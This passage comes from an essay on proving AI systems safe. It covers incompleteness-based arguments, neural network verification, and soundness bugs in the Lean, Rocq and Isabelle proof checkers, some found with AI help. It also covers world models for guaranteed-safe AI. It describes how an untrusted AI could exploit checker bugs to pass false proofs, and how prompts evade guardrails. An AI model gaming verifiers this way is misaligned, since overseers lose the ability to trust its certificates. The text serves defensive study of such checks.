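So a calibrated A never outputs "halts", although the program almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan also conclude that A always answers "don't know", but their proof does not quite establish this. A could output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, since the program's true probability of not halting, at most 1%, would still be within 0.25 of that rate. This gap doesn't affect the main point that A fails to recognise a program that nearly always halts.

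### What the human knows that the system does not

The people in these proofs assume that A is accurate, and A cannot use that assumption. They have no special insight, because without the assumption they can prove only "if A is accurate, R is safe", which a machine can prove too. If the assumption is false, their argument fails, and R may delete the file.

Another machine could make the same assumption. Let B be a system that copies A's answers, except that when the question is about R it outputs "never deletes the file". B is accurate if A is, and it solves a problem that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this in their paper, presented in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They reply, correctly, that one can write a new program that does to B what R did to A. But one can do the same to a person. Imagine a device that asks a careful engineer whether it will ever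 delete the file and deletes the file only if she says "never". She can't truthfully say "never", but colleagues who trust her can work out that the file is safe. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, an accurate and trusted engineer would not be a human-level reasoner.

The theorem therefore separates any reasoner, human or machine, from others who assume that the reasoner is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from Lucas and Penrose's argument for this reason. As with Löb's theorem, the difficulty arises when a system tries to rely on its own correctness.

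They accept that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs may come to call the system that evaluates them, since other software can call general-purpose AI. An AI agent already does this when it has a copy of the same model review its plans. But R calls the system in order to do the opposite of what it predicts, and a developer can remove that instruction from a program.

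### Guardrails and shortest programs

Two other papers start from a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which Nelson used in his failed proof that arithmetic is inconsistent. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits can produce them. Chaitin's theorem is that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity above a certain limit.

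*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this to guardrails, the filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proves that for any guardrail there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the guardrail cannot verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. But the statement in his proof has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". It concerns how far one can compress the prompt, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden.

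For example, suppose a chatbot must reject every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, some of them enormously complex, so Vassilev's theorem applies. Yet a filter that searches for the word catches them all. Realistic policies are much harder to enforce because people can express a harmful request in countless ways, but this difficulty comes from the vagueness of language, not from Chaitin's theorem. Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules is still sensible.

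Großmann (2026) reports a better-founded result about filters in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a survey of such limits. According to Großmann, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem addresses the task filters actually perform, but it concerns models built for the proof.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents a single decision as a text x that combines the situation, the system's response and the policy. For instance, x might describe a road scene, a self-driving car's decision to brake, and a rule about stopping distances. His theorem is that a sound formal system cannot prove "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity above n" once n is large enough. He infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant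 decisions of high complexity.

This doesn't follow. The system fails to prove the combined statement because it can't prove the second half, and a verifier needs only the first half. If a program can check the rule about stopping distances by calculation, even Q can prove every true case, however complicated the road scene is. Hasan's own remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each decision, as in proof-carrying code. This is a good remedy, but it works only if such proofs exist, including for decisions of high complexity.

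### Missing guarantees and false ones

Gumbau Mezquita makes the broadest case, arguing that any system general enough to count as human-level AI is for that reason impossible to certify as safe. One step of his argument is that a formal system that can describe such an AI must contain Peano arithmetic, so it is incomplete. He concludes that a verifier using it will either miss genuine safety guarantees or be inconsistent and issue false certificates.

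A verifier can make only two errors, rejecting a safe program or certifying an unsafe one, and incompleteness leads only to the first. A consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves no false "never" statements, so a verifier based on it won't certify that a program never deletes a file when the program does. Such a false certificate would require a contradiction in the axioms, and an incomplete system has none, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and is therefore complete.

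At this step Gumbau Mezquita cites *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), which uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about a system that can run any program may be easy, even though no method can answer all of them. An interpreter, for example, is a program that runs whatever program it receives. If it skips every instruction to delete a file, a short induction like the one for the heater proves that it never deletes a file, even though no method can predict in every case whether it will halt.

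Gumbau Mezquita then turns to systems that rewrite themselves. He considers a rule that converts each program into its successor and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next rewrite won't change whether this program is safe" and shows that no method can identify every program that has it. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate.

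That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the heater program replaces itself every night with a version that also displays its version number. Its behavior changes every night, but a single proof by induction shows that no version ever sets the heater above 10. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict which rewrites are possible, though he says this would sacrifice some self-improvement. A fixed proof checker imposes this restriction, and it does block some improvements that are safe but have no manageable proof.

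Two further arguments in the paper have similar limits. First, it argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI must be a general AI too, which needs its own supervisor, and so on. But a proof checker of a few hundred lines can check a proof about a program of any complexity, because whoever wrote the proof has done the difficult part. Second, it argues that any verifier that observes only finitely many cases will approve some system that behaves well in those cases and badly in others. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to the heater's proof, which is based on the program's text and covers every sequence of requests.

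### Building programs that can be proved safe

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should start with components they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then try to verify it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, and each has a proof of safety that follows from its construction.

In one of their constructions, Melo and colleagues put a filter, which they call a judge, after a neural network. The judge checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. For example, if a network should output a probability but outputs 1.3, the judge can replace this with 1. As long as the network and the judge both halt, the combined system always satisfies the judge, however the network works inside. The judge adds computing time, and the system loses some usefulness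 when the default replaces an answer. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge to be the main difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that results from a series of acceptable outputs, for instance when an AI agent runs the same network in a loop.

They also want every AI system to halt after a limited number of steps. The title of the journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, one can in principle settle any question about its outputs by trying every input, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hopelessly slow. Halting is also not necessary for a safety proof, since the heater program never halts and is easy to prove safe.

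Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness doesn't produce a universal method either. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of elementary logic that hold in every finite structure. The proof represents the complete record of a halting run as a finite structure, so a program never halts exactly when the statement "this is not a record of the program halting" holds in every finite structure. A list of all such statements would therefore identify every program that never halts. So no single method can settle every safety claim for computers of every finite size. But an engineer proving one claim doesn't need such a method. The heater's proof doesn't depend on the size of the computer's memory, so it holds for every size.

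### The size of neural networks

Verifying AI also faces a more practical obstacle than undecidability. Most advanced AI consists of neural networks that nobody designed to be easy to verify. A basic network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops, so questions about its outputs are decidable in principle. But even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, takes 6,272 bits, so there are 2⁶²⁷² possible images, far too many to test one by one.

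Verification tools use the structure of the network instead. In a common design, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or 0, whichever is larger. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two units:

- a = the larger of 0 and 2x − 1
- b = the larger of 0 and 1 − 2x

The network's output is a + b, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, so this method proves only that the output is at most 2. An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least ½, then b is 0 and the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below ½, then a is 0 and the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

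Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But every unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools combine the two methods, using quick estimates to discard most cases and splitting only those that remain. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is nonetheless NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. For a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind large language models, verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these worst-case results do not make every network or property hard to verify.

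Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks of 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network's score for one piece of advice stays below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later tools can handle far larger networks if the claim is narrow enough. In 2022 the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The claims to be proved were that the classifier's label for one particular image stays the same when some of its pixels change slightly. Many units stay on or stay off under all such changes, so there are far fewer cases to check. But a proof of this kind covers only one image and slight variations of it, and it doesn't show that the label is correct.

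A comparable proof for a language model would have to cover every text the model could receive. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by having AI turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and then verifying the code. Where that isn't possible, designers can still prove properties of the program around the network. The requests to the heater could come from a language model of any size, and the proof that the level stays at or below 10 would not change, because it holds for any requests.

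## How far a proof checker can be trusted

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan lets people trust an AI's program without reading it or its proof, as long as they can rely on the checker. A Metamath checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. But most formal proofs today are written with a *proof assistant*, a much larger program that helps people or AI systems construct a proof and then checks it. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. All three have accepted proofs of false statements because of errors in their code, and in the summer of 2026 people working with AI found five such errors in Lean within about two months.

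### From source text to verdict

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, officially came out in 2023, according to Broekhoff (2025). The statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, which Q could not prove, has a short proof in Lean:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
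```

The first line states the theorem. The other lines are instructions for Lean to use induction, prove the case n = 0 by calculation, and get from k to k + 1 by adding 1 to both sides of the induction hypothesis, "ih".

Lean first *elaborates* this text. It works out what each symbol means and runs the *tactics*, which are programs such as "induction" that build parts of a proof. The result is a *proof term*, a single expression that contains every step in full.

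The proof term then goes to the kernel. In Lean's logic every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q", for example, is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The kernel therefore checks a proof by working out its type and comparing this with the statement. For the theorem above, it does three things:

1. It checks that the proof for 0 has the type 0 + 0 = 0, by calculating 0 + 0 and getting 0.
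2. It checks that the function for the next case turns any proof of 0 + k = k into a proof of 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. By the definition of +, 0 + (k + 1) is (0 + k) + 1, so adding 1 to both sides gives the right type.
3. It applies the induction rule to these two parts, gets an object of the type "0 + n = n for every n", and finds that this matches the first line.

If everything matches, Lean records the theorem. The user can then have Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which appears in the list as an extra axiom.

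A tactic may be long, badly written or the work of an AI, but if it makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the resulting proof term. Only the kernel can create theorems. This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system, and Isabelle and Rocq also use it.

### What has to be right besides the proof

A proof checker's axioms and rules have to be consistent. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's are consistent if ZFC is consistent with added axioms for certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals.

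The kernel's code also has to follow the rules. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, stress that this is separate from whether the rules are consistent. A checker can correctly implement contradictory rules, or have bugs even though its rules are consistent. The theory must never prove a contradiction, and the checker must never accept an invalid proof, so both conditions are "never" statements.

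On the Isabelle mailing list, Matthias Schmalz pointed out that soundness depends on the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware as well as the kernel. Lean's kernel, for example, uses a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in earlier versions could in rare cases lead it to accept false results.

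Users can also add to what they rely on. Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles a calculation, runs it, and adds an axiom that the answer is right. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the proof then depends on the whole compiler, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, a statement that should have no proof.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the kernel. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company found that Lean versions up to 4.33.1 showed a tick beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, whose compiled code did not match its logical definition.

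In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert malicious code that appears in no source text, not even its own. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes that a Lean proof merely moves trust to the kernel, the compiler, the operating system and even the part of the language model that handles text. The language model doesn't belong on that list, because a correct kernel's verdict doesn't depend on where the proof came from. The others do, but people can compile a kernel with different compilers and run it on different processors. An error then gets through only if it has the same effect every time.

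Verified programs also depend on these layers when they run. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as almost 2⁶⁴ bytes. The calculation of the required space then overflows, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and tries to read the full amount into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. It could crash lean-zip, a verified program for compressed files, although the proofs about lean-zip's own code were correct.

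### Soundness bugs that stood for years

A *soundness bug* is an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of False and therefore, by explosion, of anything.

The Rocq (formerly Coq) developers keep a public list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*. It covers every version since 8.0 and gives the source of most errors, so readers can see how long those errors lasted.

| Fault | Present from | Fixed | Found by |
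|---|---|---|---|
| Misnumbered variables in the check that recursion ends | probably version 5.10 (mid-1990s) | December 2008 | Bruno Barras |
| Misnumbered variables in deciding how a type may be used | May 2006 | January 2014 | Maxime Dénès |
| A rule that blurred statements and types of data | May 2008 | September 2010 | Georgi Guninski |
| A restriction on types that modules could evade | probably version 7.4 (2003) | version 8.15.1 (2022) | Pierre-Marie Pédrot |

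Most of the people who found the bugs on the list worked on Coq. One of its developers, Enrico Tassi, ran coqchk, a separate program that rechecks finished Coq files, on a large mathematical library and found constraints that Coq had failed to store. Among the other bugs, a fast evaluator confused the cases of any type with more than 256 cases, and a translation of names into another programming language made it possible to treat True and False as the same.

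Rocq's check that recursion ends has failed repeatedly. In Rocq, as in Lean, a proof by induction is a function that calls itself, so the proof for 5 uses the proof for 4. If a function could call itself on the same input, "P holds because P holds" would count as a proof. Rocq's kernel therefore includes a guard checker, which is meant to accept a recursive function only if each recursive call is on a smaller input. Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard found that the guard checker could accept a function that passed itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on an input that wasn't smaller. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected. Stérin and Brossard also found a related gap that had appeared in version 8.20, according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating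 Fixpoint*.

Another bug involved the levels that Rocq assigns to types to prevent paradoxes like Russell's. A file could leave the check on these levels switched off without any sign of it. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* notes that the resulting proof of False used no axioms, and that Rocq's own report on the proof's assumptions showed no problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) dates the bug report for the Fedora operating system to 24 August and the corrected packages to October.

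Isabelle has had bugs too. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that its check for circular definitions followed links between constants but missed cycles that involved types, so a user could define a constant as its own negation. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses Lean's troubles in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He declines to gloat because, for all he knows, someone will find a monstrous bug in Isabelle tomorrow.

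### AI and the Lean kernel in 2026

Lean 3 had a good record, and Broekhoff's January 2025 slides mention no reported soundness bug in its kernel. Lean 4's kernel has more features, and in 2026 it had what the mathematician Terence Tao called a "summer of Lean soundness bugs" (quoted in *The Industrialization of Noise*).

| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Found by | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
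| 22 July | Stray variables in a hidden definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Running the kernel apart from the proof's own code |
| 28 July | An unchecked part of a nested type | Ramana Kumar, with AI | The latest version of nanoda, a separate checker |
| 14 September | An equality test whose answers could change | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 14 September | A skipped check on taking data out of a proof | OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
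| 14 September | An overflowing counter in the runtime | OpenAI's internal models | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

The July bug in nested types became the best known because it allowed a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving-and-tripling rule leads to 1 from every starting number. Kumar published the Lean proof, produced with AI assistance and without gaps, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length de Moura's account of the fault. Lean users can define types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel converts each such definition into a simpler one. If the definition had a parameter that its data never used, the parameter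 vanished in the conversion, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Elaboration catches the error in ordinary source text, but a proof file can contain a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel.

Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models, with finding the next three bugs. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never wrongly accepts an equality, but it misses some true ones. To save time, the kernel stored past results and combined them, so if it had found a equal to b, and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal even where the direct test would have failed. The combined results were correct, but the kernel could now reject an equality and later accept it. A carefully designed file used this change to create a type whose rule for calculation didn't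 fit its definition, and then to prove False. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits.

The counter bug was cruder. Lean uses a 32-bit counter to track how many places refer to each object in memory, and the counter overflows after about four billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could force an overflow, make the kernel keep using memory it had already released, and get it to accept a proof of False.

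According to the same notes, the September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source. That is reassuring for mathematicians who write their own proofs, but such bugs do matter for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, where every proof comes from an untrusted source that may be very good at finding errors. No intelligence can derive a falsehood from true axioms, but a more intelligent machine is more likely to find a fault in the program that checks the derivation.

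Defenders benefit from the same skill. All five faults have been fixed, and after a fix anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. Rechecking helps a mathematician more than someone who has already run a dangerous program. Nobody knows how many faults remain, and more testing cannot settle that; only a proof that the kernel is correct could.

### Verifying the checker

There are two things one might try to prove about a checker for a theory T:

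- It accepts only proofs that follow T's rules.
- It never accepts a proof of False.

The second claim, that the checker never accepts a proof of False, is stronger. If the checker also accepts every valid proof, this claim amounts to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove Con(T) unless T is inconsistent. The first claim, that the checker accepts only valid proofs, doesn't imply that T is consistent. T may well be able to prove that claim, just as it can prove that a sorting program sorts.

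In 2006, John Harrison tried to prove the stronger claim for HOL Light, a proof assistant he had written with a kernel of about 400 lines. HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), which has types for numbers, for functions on numbers, for functions on those functions, and so on. The natural consistency proof interprets every type as a set and then proceeds like ZFC's proof that PA is consistent. This requires a collection big enough to hold all these sets, and HOL cannot prove that such a collection exists.

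Harrison got around this in two ways. He first removed the axiom that an infinite type exists. All the types can then be finite, and ordinary HOL has a collection large enough to hold them, so he could use HOL Light to prove this weaker system consistent. He then restored the axiom and added another to HOL that supplies a collection large enough for all of ordinary HOL's types. In this stronger system, he proved ordinary HOL consistent. His proofs concerned a detailed model of the kernel rather than the actual program, and the model left out the kernel's rules for definitions.

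The MetaCoq project, led by Matthieu Sozeau, wrote a new checker for the core of Coq in Coq itself and published a proof of its correctness in 2020. The proof assumes *strong normalisation*, meaning that every calculation with a well-formed expression eventually ends. The checker compares expressions by calculating them, so without this property it would run for ever on some inputs. Coq can't prove strong normalisation for its own theory, because the theory's consistency follows from it. If False had a proof, calculating that proof to its simplest form would produce a basic object of the type False, and this type has none.

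Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete Lean checker written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and ran 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel when he presented it. Carneiro has been proving that it follows a formal description of Lean's rules. De Moura notes that it shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's handling of new types. A finished correctness proof would have exposed the missing check.

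Two theorem provers have been verified down to their machine code. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) verified Milawa, which can replace its own proof checker. It switches to a new checker only after proving that whatever the new one accepts also has a proof by the original rules, so it doesn't need a reflection principle. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light compiled with a verified compiler. They proved that every theorem the running program outputs follows in higher-order logic. Both results assume that the processor works as specified.

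The second theorem therefore leaves every verified checker with an assumption about consistency. In practice, this may be the smallest concern. The five Lean bugs were all coding errors of the kind that a correctness proof rules out, and de Moura describes the one behind the Collatz file as an implementation bug that did not affect Lean's theory. But problems can also come from the logic itself. The Rocq list includes a conflict between the old guard rule and a standard library axiom that makes equivalent statements equal.

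The correctness proof also has to be checked, and for Candle another proof assistant, HOL4, did this. A bug in HOL4 could have let a mistake through, but only by accident, since nobody was trying to exploit one. If the AI under suspicion had written both the new checker and its correctness proof, it could have exploited such a bug deliberately.

Proof assistants have also checked the incompleteness theorems. Natarajan Shankar had a machine-checked proof of the first theorem in 1986, and Russell O'Connor completed another in Coq in the early 2000s. The second theorem took longer because its proof has to work through the derivability conditions, which textbooks usually skip. According to the University of Cambridge's *Formalising Mathematics Using Isabelle*, nobody had mechanised it before Paulson, who published his proof in 2014. He coded formulas as finite sets instead of numbers, which avoided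 much of the arithmetic.

### Several checkers instead of one

An easier precaution is to run a proof through several checkers, written by different people, and accept it only if they all do. The main alternative checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Lean Kernel Arena website tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that an experimental variant of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 valid files and rejected all 49 invalid ones. Another checker in the arena, vow-lean-kernel, is incomplete but handles this safely by declining any file with features it does not support.

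Some of the invalid files in Lean Kernel Arena come from real failures. A file that defines a type also lists the type's rules for calculation, and a checker should work out these rules itself and compare them with the file's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* reports that the checker nanoda once accepted a file with a wrong rule for the natural numbers. It warns against comparing the file's rules with themselves.

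Multiplying failure rates overstates how much a second checker protects against an opponent who chooses the proof. If two checkers each failed on one false proof in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million, but an opponent can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each. The Collatz file passed the official kernel because of one bug and a week-old version of nanoda because of another. The old nanoda happened to accept the expression that the kernel skipped. The opponent's work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of checkers, as long as the exploits fit into one file. The failures are also not independent, since one of the three September bugs was in nanoda as well.

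A second checker is still worth having, because the opponent then needs working exploits for both at the same time. De Moura notes that an up-to-date version of the checker nanoda would have rejected the Collatz file. In its release notes of 28 July 2026, the Lean project promises to fund more independent kernels.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

A perfect kernel can still accept a proof of something the author didn't mean, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out "positive", the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If it includes conditions that no number meets, it has a trivial proof. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means, since subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero and 2 − 3 is 0.

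*AI4SLT* (2026), which reports on an AI-assisted library for the theory of machine learning, describes three wrong statements that the AI failed to catch in several rounds of review. One was an either-or claim in which both options were false for certain values. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat a gap that persists as a reason to recheck the statement.

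Software can catch cruder substitutions. The Lean tool *comparator* takes a statement from a person's file and a proof from an AI's file, then checks that the AI has proved exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. It runs the kernel separately so that code in the AI's file cannot interfere. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, this was enough to stop the bug of that date. It did not stop the bug behind the Collatz file, which survived when comparator passed the proof to a fresh copy of the same kernel. Comparator also guards against reports of success without a supporting proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a tactic called `apply?` appear to finish a proof although the kernel had never approved the theorem.

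People have to read the statement and the definitions it uses to judge whether it means what they want. This is far less work than reading the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes one release of AI-written mathematics in which the reader has twelve formal statements to examine instead of 249 pages.

### How people checked AI-written mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

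Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results were formalised in Lean. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the arguments, and errors soon appeared. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof and revised fourteen others. A kernel would reject such a step at once. Formalisation has also caught subtler mistakes in AI-written prose. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the effort to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, had two AI models write an exposition of some classic papers. In a post quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, he recalls that a company's formalisation tool found an explicit counterexample to a claim in the exposition within about a day.

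The results with Lean proofs are much better supported, but Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations lists its own review status as "unchecked". One entry is a claimed proof that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem of Lean's theory, barring another soundness bug. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses this claim and that the definitions behind it are the usual ones. OpenAI's files use a version of Lean released after the September fixes, so they at least avoid the faults that OpenAI's own models had found.

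Press reports differ on whether anyone independent has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI confirmed them, while IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until others can use the model, people should treat the claim that a single agent solved such problems in one attempt as unverified. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which Lean cannot check. Anyone with a computer can still find out whether a theorem is true by downloading its Lean file and running it through the checkers of their choice.

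## What a proof of safety says about the physical world

When a correct kernel accepts a proof that a sorting program sorts, nobody needs to observe anything to know that the theorem is true. A proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe also depends on assumptions about sensors, chemicals and people, which come from observation. If one of those assumptions is false, the synthesiser can be dangerous even if the proof passes every check.

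### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide a safety guarantee into three parts. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's seventeen authors.)

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee, such as a formal proof, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

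A specification that concerns only a program's outputs, such as "the software never orders a sequence on this list", needs no model of the outside world. But "the software never orders a sequence that could harm someone" needs a model of what molecules do inside human bodies.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
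|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated attacks that search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

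The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. But Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three of their eleven verifier levels as strong. The weakest of these three is a testing method that measures how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper suggests defining a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to cover all of them, without predicting which one will happen. A model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to step in any direction at up to three metres a second. If the range is too narrow, a real pedestrian may do something the proof did not cover, but if it is too wide, it may be impossible to prove a car safe unless it never moves.

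Specifications are difficult to write because words such as "harm" have no agreed formal definition. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful AI optimises for it. It sometimes helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can define "pedestrian" by the pixels in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define using positions and speeds.

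### A valid proof about a water tank

The earlier proof about a heater showed that its dial never goes above 10. A household cares more about the temperature of the water. Suppose the specification is that the water in a tank never gets hotter than 60 °C, and the world model consists of three assumptions:

1. When the heater is on, the water warms by at most 2 °C a minute.
2. When the heater is off, the water does not warm.
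3. The thermometer shows the true temperature.

The controller reads the thermometer once a minute. If the reading is 58 °C or less, it runs the heater for the next minute, and otherwise it keeps the heater off.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the water is at 60 °C or below when a minute begins. If the reading is 58 °C or less, the water is also at 58 °C or less (assumption 3), so it reaches at most 60 °C (assumption 1). If the reading is above 58 °C, the heater is off, so the water gets no hotter (assumption 2). So water that starts at or below 60 °C never goes above it.

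If limescale makes the thermometer read 5 °C too low, it shows 58 °C when the water is at 63 °C. The controller then turns the heater on, and the water can reach 65 °C. Every step of the proof is still correct, and a checker would still accept it, but the proof no longer guarantees safety because assumption 3 has become false.

The designer could replace assumption 3 with the weaker assumption that the thermometer is accurate to within 5 °C. The original controller can then no longer be proved safe, but a controller that turns the heater off above a reading of 53 °C can, because the water is at most 58 °C when the thermometer reads 53 °C. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution in world models. The drawback is that if the thermometer reads 5 °C too high, the controller turns the heater off once the water passes 48 °C.

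The specification can also be wrong. A controller that never turns the heater on satisfies "the water never gets hotter than 60 °C". But the tank would stay lukewarm, which lets *Legionella* grow, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The checker would still accept a proof that this controller meets the specification, because the specification doesn't require the water to be hot.

### How uncertainty about the model adds up

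One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

Their first reply is that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps should give at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the system will meet its specification. If the chance for the water tank is one in a million each minute, the guarantee is about 99.9% for a day but only about 59% for a year. These figures are lower limits, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the drop over a year shows why they suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They also want a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree.

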